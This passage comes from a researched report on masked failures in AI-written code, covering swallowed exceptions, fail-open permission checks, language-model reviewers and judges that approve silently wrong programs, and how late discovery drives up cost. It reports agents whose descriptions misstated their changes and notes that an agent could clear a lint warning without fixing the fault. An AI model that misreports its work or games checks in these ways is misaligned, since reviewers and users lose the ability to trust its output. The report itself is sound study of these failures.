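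Giving the agents more time didn't solve the problem. When Ning and colleagues raised the time limit from one minute to ten, the share of Java tests that passed rose from 10.5% to 92.4%, averaged over the three agents. But between five and ten minutes, the score for how closely their Java mock assertions matched the reference tests fell from 62% to 59%. An agent can tell from a failed test that something is wrong, but seldom what the test should require.

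Tests without mocks also let many faults through. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li et al., 2026) summarises several audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software. In one audit, 29.6% of the repairs that had seemed correct were wrong or broke something else. In another, manual checks reduced the share of problems counted as solved by GPT-4 from 12.47% to 3.97%. GPT-4 is an old model, and many of the faults were probably ordinary bugs, so these figures don't measure how often tests miss masked failures today.

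### Static analysis

Static analysis tools read code without running it. `save_order` is valid Python and always returns the same type of value, so a tool that checks syntax and types will find nothing wrong. A rule against empty handlers won't catch it either, because this handler contains a log line. Several common tools also have a rule against catching every exception, which does apply here.

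Parris argues that code full of masked failures can pass standard static analysis, but offers no measurements. The claim seems too broad, since the code checker SonarQube reported badly handled exceptions in generated Java programs. The claim is more plausible for silent fallbacks such as `row.get("price", 0)`, which look the same as harmless defaults.

Even when a tool reports the handler, the warning blocks the change only if the project enforces that rule. Many projects treat such warnings as advice, which is understandable because a broad handler at the top of a program is good practice. An agent that has to remove the warning can do so without fixing the fault, for example by catching only `DatabaseError` and still returning "ok".

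*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Liu and others on problems that agents introduced and static analysis tools detected. Of these, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the projects. The figure covers problems of every kind, including trivial ones. Some of the other 77.3% may have disappeared because a programmer deleted or replaced the code around them, not because anyone deliberately fixed them.

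### A language model as reviewer

A language model can review more code than most teams have time to read, and it could recognise the handler in `save_order` as suspicious. The trading experiment by Wang and colleagues tests how much such a reviewer notices when a program runs but does the wrong thing. It has a useful design, because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about which programs are correct:

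1. The researchers assemble a trading strategy from ready-made parts, which gives them a correct reference program.
2. A language model rewrites the strategy as an informal message of 40 to 120 words from a trader.
3. The model under test writes a program from the message.
4. Both programs run on the same two years of Bitcoin prices, in steps of 15 minutes, and the researchers compare their positions at every step.

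Here, a silent failure is a program that runs to the end but differs from the reference in more than 10% of the steps that count. On a set of 200 tasks, all of Claude Opus 5.5's programs ran, but 55 failed silently. GPT-5.4-mini produced 189 programs that ran, and 142 of those failed silently.

The researchers then gave the messages and programs to Claude Sonnet 4, with a prompt from another trading benchmark that uses a model to judge whether code matches a description. The judge approved every program it saw:

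| Author of the programs | Programs judged | Approved | Silent failures among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 200 | 200 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 163 | 163 | 120 |

The budget ran out before the judge could assess the other 26 programs by GPT-5.4-mini. To test whether the judge would reject anything, the researchers gave it seven messages paired with programs for a different strategy, and it rejected all seven. The judge could therefore detect when a program used the wrong strategy, but it missed faulty versions of the right one.

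One of the faults concerned the stop-loss, a rule that sells when the price has fallen too far below the purchase price. Suppose a trader buys at $100 and sets a 5% stop-loss, at $95. If the price falls by 1% in each step, a correct program sells after the sixth fall, at about $94. The faulty programs measured the fall from the latest price instead of the purchase price. They would sell only if the price dropped 5% in a single step, so they could keep the holding through a slow decline of any size. The faulty code still contains a stop-loss with the right percentage, so a reader who compares it with the trader's message finds everything the trader asked for.

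Most of these failures are probably ordinary bugs in the sense used earlier. The stop-loss example raises no exception, so the program has no error to hide. The researchers describe mistakes in the trading logic, but they inspected only some of the programs and didn't categorize the faults. The experiment therefore doesn't show what share of swallowed exceptions a model would miss. A catch-all handler that returns "ok" may well be easier for a model to find than a misplaced stop-loss.

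The judge was also weaker than it could have been. Sonnet 4 is much older than Opus 5.5, and the researchers had switched off its extended reasoning. The prompt asked it whether the program matched the description, rather than asking it to look for errors. A newer model with a better prompt would probably reject some of the faulty programs. Some of the failures may also have come from unclear messages, in which case the judge was right to approve a reasonable reading. Even so, the judge rejected none of the 175 silent failures, which is a very poor result, and the prompt comes from a published benchmark that relies on such judgements.

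In a small test more directly about error handling, Parris had the language model minimax-m2 apply the AIRA checks to three files where the scanner had already found problems.

| File | Checks the scanner failed | Of those, checks the model passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| `deliberation.py` | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| `startup.py` | 8 | 8 | 100% |

Parris takes this as a sign that models miss masked failures when reviewing code, as well as producing them when writing it. The checks the model tended to pass included those for swallowed exceptions, scattered fallbacks and degraded output presented as reliable.

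Disagreement with the scanner is weak evidence that the model was wrong, because not every pattern the scanner flags is a defect. If `startup.py` deliberately continues without an optional component, the model may be right to pass it even if the scanner fails it. Nobody reports checking which was right in the 17 disagreements. The test also covers only one model and three files from a single system, and Parris describes it as exploratory.

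The same model reported no problems in a 1,124-file repository where the scanner had reported 3,297. This result is even weaker evidence because the repository did not fit into the prompt, so the model saw only part of it. A better test would be to plant known masked failures among legitimate fallbacks and count how many of each the reviewer reports.

### Human reviewers

A reviewer who knows the shop might ask what happens when the database rejects an order, but many changes go through with no recorded review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Duma and others, who found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. The share that nobody read is presumably lower, since someone can read a change without leaving a comment or an approval. Another study cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests tend to be finished within minutes or hours.

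Reviewers who are short of time may rely on the agent's description of its own work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues review research in which agents' descriptions occasionally misstated what the change did. Even an accurate description is weak evidence that the code works. In one version of the trading experiment, Wang and colleagues had models identify the parts of the strategy from a list before writing the code. Of the 1,767 programs that ran and for which the model had identified every part correctly, 79.2% still failed silently. An agent could likewise describe `save_order` as storing the order and handling database errors, and a reviewer might accept that description without noticing what the function does after an error.

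The amount of code makes careful reading harder. Hassan and colleagues describe a developer who spends about an hour and a half writing specifications for seven tasks and receives 28 pull requests, four for each task. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take seven hours. Choosing among several versions could also favour masked failures. If three versions of `save_order` crash on a long note during a demonstration and the fourth hides the error and prints "ok", the fourth will look like the best.

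`save_order` also looks careful in the diff, the list of changed lines that a reviewer sees. It has a `try` block, a log message and a clear return value, while the safer version is just a call to `db.insert`. The complaints about Claude's code suggest that experienced programmers may well be suspicious of the handler. But none of the studies above tested how often people notice such handlers, so we don't know whether people do better than the language model in the trading experiment.

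### Monitoring

Once the function is live, the shop's monitoring might count crashes, unhandled exceptions and error pages. `save_order` produces none of these. The web server records each lost order as a successful request because the function returned normally.

If 0.5% of the shop's 10,000 daily orders have notes longer than 200 characters, the shop loses 50 orders a day while its error count stays at zero. As with the free orders, the drop is too small to stand out from chance variation of about 100 orders a day. If the shop first tried the new version on some customers and compared error counts, `save_order` would appear more reliable than a version that raised an exception for every rejected order.

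Anyone who searches the log can still find the warning, but agents don't always log one. Hassan and colleagues cite a study of 4,550 pull requests by agents, which often handled logging inconsistently. Developers corrected many of these problems during review and integration, so an unreviewed change is more likely to reach production with logging faults.

The shop would discover the loss on the first day if, instead of counting errors, it compared the number of confirmations it sent with the number of orders in the database. The two totals would differ by 50, regardless of chance variation in sales. As with a count of free orders, somebody would have to set up the comparison first.

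## Security checks that let requests through when they break

The shop would eventually learn that `save_order` was losing orders, because customers would complain. A broken security check may produce no complaints, because the people it wrongly lets through have no reason to report it. A check fails open if it lets requests through when it breaks, and fails closed if it refuses them.

### A permission check, written twice

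Suppose the shop's staff use an internal website where managers can issue refunds. Before each refund, the program asks an identity service, a separate server that records who may do what:

```python
def is_allowed(user, action):
    try:
        reply = identity.check(user, action, timeout=2)
        return reply.allowed
    except Exception as err:
        logger.warning("Permission check failed: %s", err)
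        return True
```

If the service doesn't answer within two seconds, the call raises a `TimeoutError`, and the handler logs a warning and returns `True`. While the service is down, any employee can issue refunds, and so can anyone who has broken into an employee's account.

Whoever wrote the handler probably meant to let managers keep working during an outage. But like the one in `get_price`, it also catches programming mistakes, so a misspelling such as `reply.alowed` would let all employees issue refunds all the time. A test with a manager would still pass, while one with a sales assistant would expose the misspelling but not what happens after a timeout.

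Changing the last line to `return False` would make the check fail closed, but it would still hide the failure. The website would tell managers that they lack permission, and an administrator might respond by giving them rights they don't need. It is better to distinguish "no" from "don't know":

```python
def is_allowed(user, action):
    try:
        reply = identity.check(user, action, timeout=2)
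    except TimeoutError as err:
        raise PermissionUnknown(user, action) from err
    return reply.allowed is True
```

The website can catch `PermissionUnknown` and ask the manager to try again in a few minutes. The code needs `is True` because Python treats any non-empty text as true in a condition. Without it, the text "false" in a reply would count as permission.

| Situation | Version that fails open | Version that fails closed |
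|---|---|---|
| A manager requests a refund | Allowed | Allowed |
| A sales assistant requests a refund | Refused | Refused |
| The identity service times out | Allowed for everyone | Error, no refund |
| The code misspells `allowed` | Allowed for everyone | Error, no refund |
| The service replies with the text "false" | Allowed | Refused |

The calling code can still undo this. If it wraps the check in its own `try` block, ignores the exception and issues the refund, the whole program fails open again.

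An attacker may be able to cause an outage by flooding the identity service with requests until it stops answering in time. The attacker can then choose when the check breaks, even if it would break by accident for only a few minutes a year.

### Signatures, certificates, filters, limits and logs

A payment company might send an online shop a signed message when a customer has paid. If the shop's code can't load the key for checking the signature and skips the check, it will accept a forged payment message from anybody. The same can happen when code mistakes a function's error value for a normal result, which is called the semipredicate problem. For example, a verification function might return 1 for a valid signature, 0 for an invalid one and −1 if it couldn't finish. The condition `if verify(message)` accepts −1 as well as 1, because Python and C treat any nonzero number as true.

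GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists an advisory about fast-jwt under failing open. Fast-jwt is a library for signed login tokens, and the advisory cites a rule in the token standard that requires programs to reject a token when they don't understand an extension it marks as critical.

Certificates let a program confirm that it has reached the right server. An expired certificate is often an innocent mistake, so a programmer or an agent may add a fallback that retries the connection without the check. That fallback also connects to impostors, which the check exists to prevent. Some programs also check with a separate service whether a certificate has been withdrawn. If they accept the certificate when no reply arrives, an attacker who controls the connection can get a withdrawn certificate accepted by blocking the reply.

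Input filters are even easier for an outsider to break. If a virus scanner crashes on a malformed file and the handler accepts the upload anyway, an attacker needs only one file that triggers the crash. The program could instead set the file aside until the scanner has checked it.

The case for failing open is stronger for rate limits, which restrict how often someone can do something. Suppose the shop allows five login attempts per account per minute and keeps the count in a shared cache. If the cache fails and the program refuses every login, nobody can use the site. If it drops the limit, attackers can guess passwords as fast as the servers answer. As a compromise, each server could keep its own count during the outage. With ten servers, an attacker would get at most 50 guesses per account per minute.

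A program that ignores a failed write to its audit log loses evidence of what people did, even though the failure itself gives nobody access. An investigator may later conclude that nobody opened a customer's file when somebody did. Numbering the records would at least reveal the loss, because a jump from 502 to 504 shows that 503 is missing. The program could instead refuse each action until it has stored the record, but then an attacker could stop the whole system by filling the disk. Slides from James Madison University recommend preventing large log files so that the logging system doesn't itself become a vulnerability.

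### How the standard catalogues classify it

MITRE's *CWE-636*, the catalogue entry on not failing securely, covers designs that fall back to a less secure state than necessary after an error. In one example, after connection attempts failed, a web browser dropped a restriction on which server a web address could refer to, so attackers could point the address at a different server. The AWS server that skipped its policy check after failing to start properly belongs to a narrower type that MITRE lists under this entry, in which software keeps running when initialisation fails.

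MITRE's *CWE-390* covers code that detects an error but doesn't act on it. In its Java example, the handler returns an empty value after any error and, according to a comment, is there only so that the code compiles. The entry recommends fixing the problem and retrying, or alerting the user and then either continuing or stopping. Continuing would be the wrong choice for a permission check. `is_allowed` shows that the two weaknesses can occur separately, since it acts on the error by logging it but still fails open.

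The program pam_usb, which lets people log in to Linux with a removable drive, silently ignored errors when it lacked permission to open input devices. CVELogic's *CWE-390* page lists this vulnerability, which was published in May 2026.

According to MITRE's entry on generic exceptions, CWE-396, a handler that catches everything can obscure an attacker's activity because it makes errors harder to investigate. If malformed requests cause unusual exceptions in the permission check, the log shows the same "Permission check failed" warning as it does for a slow server.

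All three entries belong to "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which CPO Magazine reports is a new tenth category in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten. OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes the list as a broad consensus about the most critical security risks to web applications. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), a blog post by a training company, explains that the category covers programs that don't prevent an unusual situation, don't notice it or respond to it badly.

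| Classification | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-636 | Falling back to a less secure state after an error | `is_allowed` returns `True` after a timeout |
| CWE-390 | Detecting an error and doing nothing about it | A handler for a failed signature check contains only `pass` |
| CWE-396 | Catching errors that need different treatment | One handler catches both a timeout and a misspelt attribute |
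| OWASP A10:2025 | 24 weaknesses, including these three | Any of the above, but also a crash |

The OWASP category is much broader than failing open. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* also lists uncaught exceptions, division by zero and error messages that reveal sensitive information. A program that crashes and one that hides the same error can both fall into it, so a company can't tell whether its checks fail open just by counting findings in this category. Engineers need the full traceback when something fails, but the entries on error messages imply that website visitors should get a short message without internal details.

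### The 170 silent failures in code repair

Security researchers also use the term "silent failure" for faults that have little to do with error handling. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* for repairs that pass the available functional tests but still contain a security weakness. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. The agents had to write a secure version of insecure code in 85 tasks and repair a known vulnerability from a real project in the other 65.

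The frameworks produced 1,030 usable runs. An automated screen flagged 252 of the runs that had passed the tests, and the researchers read those 252 and confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 39 of these failures, the evidence that an attacker could exploit the weakness was less direct than in the others.

| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Kept a dangerous function from the original code | 42 |
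| Introduced a new vulnerability | 41 |
| Added a defence that was incomplete or easy to get around | 36 |
| Left out a defence that the task required | 22 |
| Wrote a secret, such as a signing key, into the code | 10 |
| Left the code's safety dependent on how somebody deploys it | 9 |
| Other | 10 |

None of the ten labels behind this table concerns error handling, and Bai and colleagues don't report how many cases involved it. At least 56 clearly didn't: the 42 dangerous functions, the ten secrets and four cases of unfiltered input from the last row. The other 114 could include some checks that fail open, but the researchers' examples are mostly conventional vulnerabilities. In one, the original code ran a system command built from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the command. The flaw didn't depend on any operation failing, and the tests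 passed because they used only harmless inputs.

The ten secrets most resemble the masked failures described earlier, because an invented signing key is a form of placeholder data. The login code may work perfectly, but anyone who reads the source code can use the key to forge a login.

The study would probably have missed most checks that fail open, even if they were common. It screened code with Bandit, a security scanner for Python, and counted only high-severity findings. It also gave each repair a risk score and flagged scores of at least 15. Input from a web request added 4 points, each type of dangerous operation added 6 to 12 or more, and the original weakness, if still present, added 10. `is_allowed` contains no dangerous operation, so even in a program that reads web requests and still has its original weakness, it would score only 4 + 10 = 14.

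For the same reason, the figure of 170 out of 1,030 (16.5%) isn't a rate of masked failure. It also isn't a general rate of insecure repairs, because the researchers chose later tasks to find more examples of particular faults.

Many of the multi-agent frameworks' failures had passed an AI reviewer. In one case, a planning agent forgot to require that file paths stay inside a safe folder, a coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it was functionally complete. A reviewer who checked `is_allowed` for functional completeness would probably approve it too. But Bai and colleagues studied only faults that reached the final code, so we can't tell from their sample how many others the reviewers caught.

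### Few direct measurements

Direct measurements of how often AI-written checks fail open are scarce, and none of the studies discussed so far provides one. Parris's comparison of swallowed exceptions comes closest, but the scanner doesn't distinguish a swallowed exception in a permission check from one in a spelling checker.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* found that about 4% of agents' pull requests (1,293) concerned security. In these, agents mostly did supporting work such as testing, documentation, configuration and improved error handling, and less often fixed vulnerabilities. A new error handler around a permission check may look like an improvement even if it lets requests through when the check breaks. Reviewers took longer over security-related changes and accepted them less often, so they may have rejected some bad handlers. But the researchers found these changes by searching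 titles and descriptions for keywords, so the sample could easily omit a permission check that an agent wrote as part of an ordinary feature.

Vulnerability databases don't show how often AI-written checks fail this way, because their reports don't usually show whether a person or a model wrote the code. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists 129 vulnerabilities, including one in the AI assistant OpenClaw, whose message handlers could let requests through when a field was missing. The OpenClaw entry is a duplicate that GitHub has since withdrawn, so the list isn't an exact count. To measure the problem properly, researchers would have to collect checks written by agents and by people, switch off the services those checks depend on, and count how many let a forbidden request through.

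### When failing closed causes an outage

If the whole shop depends on one identity service and checks fail closed, a fault in that service can stop everything. O'Reilly's *Failure to Handle Errors Correctly*, an extract from a book on software security, points out that a crash is a denial of service and can therefore be a security problem, especially on a server. An attacker who can overload a check that fails closed can lock out everyone else, even without gaining access.

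Suppose managers request 1,000 legitimate refunds during an hour when the identity service is down. If each delay costs the shop $3 in staff time and goodwill, failing closed costs $3,000. If failing open lets through two fraudulent refunds of $200 each, it costs $400. Failing open is cheaper as long as fewer than 15 fraudulent refunds get through (15 × $200 = $3,000).

This calculation works only if fraud is as rare during an outage as at other times. If an employee discovers that refunds need no permission while the service is down, or an outsider causes the outage on purpose, there could be 50 fraudulent refunds, costing $10,000. If `is_allowed` also controls who can export the customer database, one wrong approval could cost more than all the delayed refunds put together, because a manager can issue a delayed refund an hour later but the shop can't recall a stolen copy of the database.

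The shop can often avoid choosing between refusing everybody and admitting everybody. It could reuse the identity service's earlier responses for up to five minutes, which would cover short outages, although an employee dismissed within those five minutes could still issue refunds. It could also allow refunds of up to $20 during an outage and have somebody review them the next day. A hundred fraudulent refunds would then cost at most $2,000. Exports of customer data would stay blocked.

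MITRE recommends dividing a system so that a failure in one part doesn't affect the rest. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends data only to the computer that should receive it. An attacker can overload the switch's address table, which causes some switches to send data to every connected computer. The network stays up, but the attacker can read other people's traffic. If the switch limits how many addresses each connection can add, the attack affects only the attacker's connection.

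Failing open is sometimes right. An electronic lock on a fire exit should release when the power fails, because a locked door could kill people. A hospital may want doctors to be able to open an unconscious patient's record while the permission service is down, provided somebody checks each use afterwards.

The programmer who writes a check seldom knows how much harm a refused refund or a stolen database would do. The people responsible for the service should decide whether a broken check lets requests through, with advice from whoever is responsible for security. They should also consider people outside the company, because customers bear much of the harm if their addresses leak. MITRE suggests letting administrators configure how a product responds to a failure, but with safe defaults. The AWS server let customers choose, but they had to switch on the safer setting themselves.

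A coding agent asked only to "check the user's permission" hasn't been told whether to allow or refuse requests when the check breaks. Refusing them (failing closed) is then usually the better default, because a manager who can't issue a refund will probably complain within minutes, and somebody can reconsider the choice. If the check instead lets requests through (fails open), the shop may not realize it had a choice.

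## What it costs to find a masked failure late

A masked failure may need the same one-line fix as a crash, but the line is much harder to find. There is seldom a traceback pointing to it. People usually first notice something odd in another program that uses the false data. By then, false records have piled up and programmers have many code changes to suspect.

### Three weeks of false zeros

Suppose an electricity supplier has 10,000 customers, who use 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day on average. Every night, a program written by a coding agent reads the meter files and stores each household's consumption:

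```python
usage = record.get("kwh", 0)
save_usage(record["meter"], day, usage)
```

On 1 September, the maker of one meter model renames the field `kwh` to `energy_kwh`. The program now stores 0 for all 520 meters of this model. Twenty are in empty homes that use no energy, so each day 500 records are false and about 5,000 kWh (5% of the total) go missing.

A second program forecasts demand from the average of the last 28 days, and the company uses the forecast to buy electricity. After *n* days of false zeros, the forecast is too low by 5% × *n*/28. That is 1.25% after one week, 2.5% after two and 3.6% after 20 days. If the company investigates only errors above 3.5%, it doesn't look for a cause until about 22 September, and it then starts with the forecasting program, which has no fault.

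The diagnosis might go like this:

1. Save the evidence. The company deletes meter files after 14 days, so those for 1 to 7 September have already gone. The team stops the deletion first, because a three-day search would otherwise cost it three more days of files.
2. Test the obvious suspect. Somebody changed the forecasting program on 8 September. The team runs the older version on the same stored readings and gets the same low forecast.
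3. Find the stage where the data go wrong. The grid operator measures the supplier's total consumption separately. Its figures match the stored totals until 31 August and are 5,000 kWh a day higher afterwards. The consumption figures in one day's meter files add up to the operator's total, so the error must arise between the files and the database.
4. Find the false records. The number of zeros rose from 40 to 540 a day on 1 September, and 520 of the 540 come from one meter model.
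5. Reproduce the fault. A file from one of these meters contains `energy_kwh` instead of `kwh`. The program stores 0 for it, but raises `KeyError: 'kwh'` if the team changes the first line to `record["kwh"]`.

Programmers often look for a faulty change by binary search. They test the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeat with the half that contains the fault. With 42 changes in three weeks, they would need at most six tests. Here the method would fail because the change that caused the trouble happened outside the company, and even August's version stores 0 when it reads a September file.

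### Repairing the stored data

The new code accepts either field name and raises an exception if both are missing:

```python
usage = (record["energy_kwh"] if "energy_kwh" in record
         else record["kwh"])
```

Repairing the data takes longer. The team runs the corrected program on the saved files for 8 to 21 September, which restores 7,000 of the 10,500 false records. It does not replace every zero with an average, because that would record false consumption for the empty homes. The team writes the results to a separate table and checks that only this meter model's records have changed and that the daily totals match the grid operator's. Then it replaces the old values and keeps a copy of them.

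For the first week, the team can recover only a total. Each meter keeps a running count, which the company also records on the first of every month. If a household used 210 kWh from 1 to 21 September and the 14 restored days account for 140, it used 70 in the missing week. The team can store 10 kWh for each of those days and mark the values as estimates. The bill will be right if the price is the same every day, but nobody can tell which day the household used the most electricity.

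The company also has to recalculate its forecasts and correct any bills based on the false readings. If it billed 250 of the affected customers for the first 14 days at $0.20 per kWh, each bill was $28 too low, and the total shortfall was $7,000.

| | Exception on the first night | Found after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | `KeyError: 'kwh'` and a line number | A forecast that is 3.6% too low |
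| Possible causes | The latest changes | 42 changes inside the company, and others outside it |
| Records to restore | 500 | 10,500 |
| Meter files | All available | First week deleted |
| Bills to correct | None | 250 |

### The hundredfold claim

Programmers often hear that a defect costs 100 times as much to fix after release. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) gives that figure for problems found after delivery instead of during requirements and design, but puts it closer to five for small, non-critical systems. Another popular set of figures, credited to IBM's Systems Sciences Institute, puts the relative cost at 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who investigates such claims, traced these figures to a 1987 textbook by Roger Pressman, which cites only course notes.

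Menzies and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 projects and found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not consistently take much more effort. *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs* gives some evidence to the contrary. It examined 37 projects at the bank BGL BNP Paribas and found that bugs discovered after release were more complex to fix, with changes to several source files and to configuration files. But complex bugs may be more likely to escape testing, in which case the delay didn't make them complex.

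None of these multipliers applies directly to the electricity supplier, because they compare phases of a project and the supplier's costs grew with each night of false data. The code repair was as small after three weeks as it would have been on the first night. Nearly all the additional work went into finding the fault and restoring records, and a program that stores nothing would have had no records to restore. A single multiplier for all late bugs is therefore little help in estimating the cost of a masked failure.

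### Ignored errors in large systems

Much better evidence links bad error handling to serious failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data on many computers. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly.

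| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| It caught too many types of error and shut down the whole system | 8% |
| It was unfinished, with a "TODO" comment | 2% |
| It had another mistake that any test of the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| It had a more complex mistake | 34% |
| Nothing; the cause lay elsewhere | 8% |

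The 92% therefore covers more than swallowed exceptions, which fit only the first row and perhaps the third. The second row contains the opposite mistake. In one case, a brief fault in a central server made every storage computer in a cluster shut down, because a handler meant for incompatible software versions also caught every other error.

A failure in the database HBase resembles `get_price` more closely. HBase splits a table region when it grows too large. An exception interrupted a split after HBase had removed the old region's entry, and the handler only logged "split failed". HBase never created the new regions, and users lost data. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry.

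Yuan and colleagues also found that 76% of all 198 failures left an explicit error message in the log. But when they reproduced 73 of the failures with as little other activity as possible, the median failure produced 824 log messages. An engineer reading a real system's log would have had far more to get through.

The researchers wrote a simple checker, Aspirator, to detect the mistakes in the first three rows. It found 121 new bugs and 379 doubtful practices in nine systems, and raised 115 false alarms. They also ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers.

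Most of the catastrophic failures were hard to miss. Of the 48, 19 involved actual or possible data loss, 17 an unexpected shutdown and nine a hang. Only one produced an incorrect result. Incorrect results were much more common among the other 150 failures, with 43 cases, but mishandled errors caused only 25% of those 150 failures. The study shows that ignoring an error can bring down a large system, but it provides little evidence about false data that nobody notices for weeks.

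### Bad handlers and later defects

de Pádua and Shang (2018), in *Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects*, looked at 17 bad habits in exception handling. They used the Java projects Hadoop and Hibernate and the C# project Umbraco, and tested whether files with a given habit had more defects after a release. Their models took account of other known predictors, such as a file's size and how often programmers had changed it. Most of the 17 habits made no significant difference. The table shows how much the estimated probability of a defect rises when a file's measure for a habit is 10% above average.

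| Habit | Project | Rise in defect probability |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers that do nothing effective | Umbraco | 2.9% |
| Handlers that do nothing effective | Hibernate | 0.8% |
| Catch-all handlers, combined with the number and length of handlers | Umbraco | 10.5% |
| Ignoring a request to interrupt a thread | Hadoop | 1.4% |
| Logging an exception and raising it again | Hadoop | 0.3% |

The largest number is hard to interpret because it covers several measures that rise and fall together. Files with many long handlers may have more defects whether or not the handlers catch everything. Other results don't support a simple rule. In Hadoop, defects were more likely in files that logged more of their exceptions, but also in files that passed more exceptions to their callers. In Hibernate, defects were less likely where handlers wrapped an exception in a new one, as the earlier `PriceUnavailable`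 example does. De Pádua and Shang don't claim that any of these habits causes defects.

Ebert, Castor and Serebrenik (2015), in *An Exploratory Study on Exception Handling Bugs in Java Programs*, collected 220 reported exception-handling bugs from the programming tool Eclipse and the web server Tomcat. Developers took about as long to fix these as other bugs. The median was 36 days against 38 in Eclipse and 587 against 512 in Tomcat, and neither difference was significant. However, the researchers counted from the day each bug was reported. For the electricity supplier, the count would start on 22 September and leave out the previous three weeks, when most of the damage occurred.

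Only two of the 220 bugs came from empty handlers, but 19 of 113 developers named empty handlers as a cause of exception-handling bugs they had fixed. Perhaps they remembered a few annoying cases well. Such bugs may also seldom reach a bug tracker under their real cause, because the person reporting a wrong total doesn't know an exception was involved. Ebert and colleagues suspect that exception-handling bugs are under-reported in general. They also found that developers often used empty handlers as part of a bug fix.

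### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives the most detailed record of how long such failures last in software partly written by AI. Wu runs a personal assistant that collects information, summarises it with language models and sends messages to its user. The system, which Anthropic's Claude helped to write, has about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was broken while every automatic check reported no problem.

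These failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's messages noticed roughly 70% of them, for instance because a summary looked thin or didn't arrive. Wu then reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing governance checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. For months, 67 of those checks passed without checking anything, because the program that ran them looked for their code under the wrong field name and ran an empty string instead.

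Four incidents belong to a class that Wu calls *fail-plausible*, in which the system turns an internal error into a believable false message. One began with a single malformed character:

1. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the server replied with an error.
2. A logging function printed the error message to the channel that the script used for its results.
3. The script stored the error message as if it were a summary of the user's notes.
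4. A second request asked a model to find common themes in the summaries. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the user.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had no such crisis. Wu broke the chain by redirecting the log messages to a separate channel, which took a few characters of code. In one respect, this error was worse than a false 0 from `get_price`, because it reached the user with a story that explained it.

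One of the four incidents counts against Wu's view that this class is specific to systems built on language models. For weeks, a weekly review job could not reach its model, so a fallback sent leftover headings as the review, and the status file recorded that the model had written it. This was an ordinary silent fallback in which no model invented anything.

The 60-day case shows how a masked failure can also mislead the people investigating it and prolong the diagnosis. Backups to an external disk were failing, and Wu ruled out six explanations over several weeks. The cause was a privacy rule in Apple's macOS that denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. The same rule blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the scripts recorded as normal. Wu elsewhere calls this a 60-day investigation, so the figure evidently includes time spent looking for the cause and is a poor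 measure of how long a failure can go unnoticed.

Claude's help sometimes added to the work. Wu writes that an AI collaborator quickly matches symptoms to plausible fixes, and describes five successive fixes to a problem that only required copying one file. In another case, an automated tool added a line to eight scripts without the import it needed. All eight raised a `NameError`, which a handler caught, skipping the new validation.

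The incidents come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu selected them because they were silent, so they can't show what share of all failures is silent, and they exclude failures that nobody has discovered yet. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, and Claude drafted the paper. Wu doesn't compare the system with one written by people, so the record can't show that AI-written code stays silently broken for longer.

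### Follow-up fixes to agents' code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made such a comparison for repairs in general. They looked for pull requests that repaired earlier ones, which popular open-source projects had accepted in the first half of 2025. A repair had to change at least one of the same files and be accepted within 30 days. Two people labelled a sample of the candidates, and a language model judged the rest. Judged against one researcher's labels, 90% of the repairs the model identified were genuine.

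| Author of the original change | Accepted changes | Repaired within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2,012 | 74 | 3.68% |
| Person | 4,063 | 95 | 2.34% |

Agents' changes needed about 13 more repairs per 1,000. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In a larger sample of agents' changes, the agent that made the change also submitted the repair in 69.6% of cases, so a repair may have taken a person only a few minutes.

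The count includes bugs of every kind but would leave out most masked failures that surface late. The supplier's program could have worked for months before the meter's field changed, in which case the 30 days would have ended long before the first false zero. The method also misses repairs made in a different file.

The main evidence on working time is Twiss's estimate, in the article about the missing column, that a task which used to take five hours with an AI assistant, and perhaps ten without one, now more often takes seven or eight. This is one practitioner's impression, without a log of tasks or hours, and it covers all the work on a task, not just the search for hidden errors.

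None of these studies separately measures the time spent debugging masked failures in AI-written code. To measure it, a company would have to record when each failure began, when somebody noticed it, and how many hours people spent finding the cause and repairing the data. Wu asks that incident reports include how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, which ordinary bug trackers don't record.

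## What makes AI-written code report its failures

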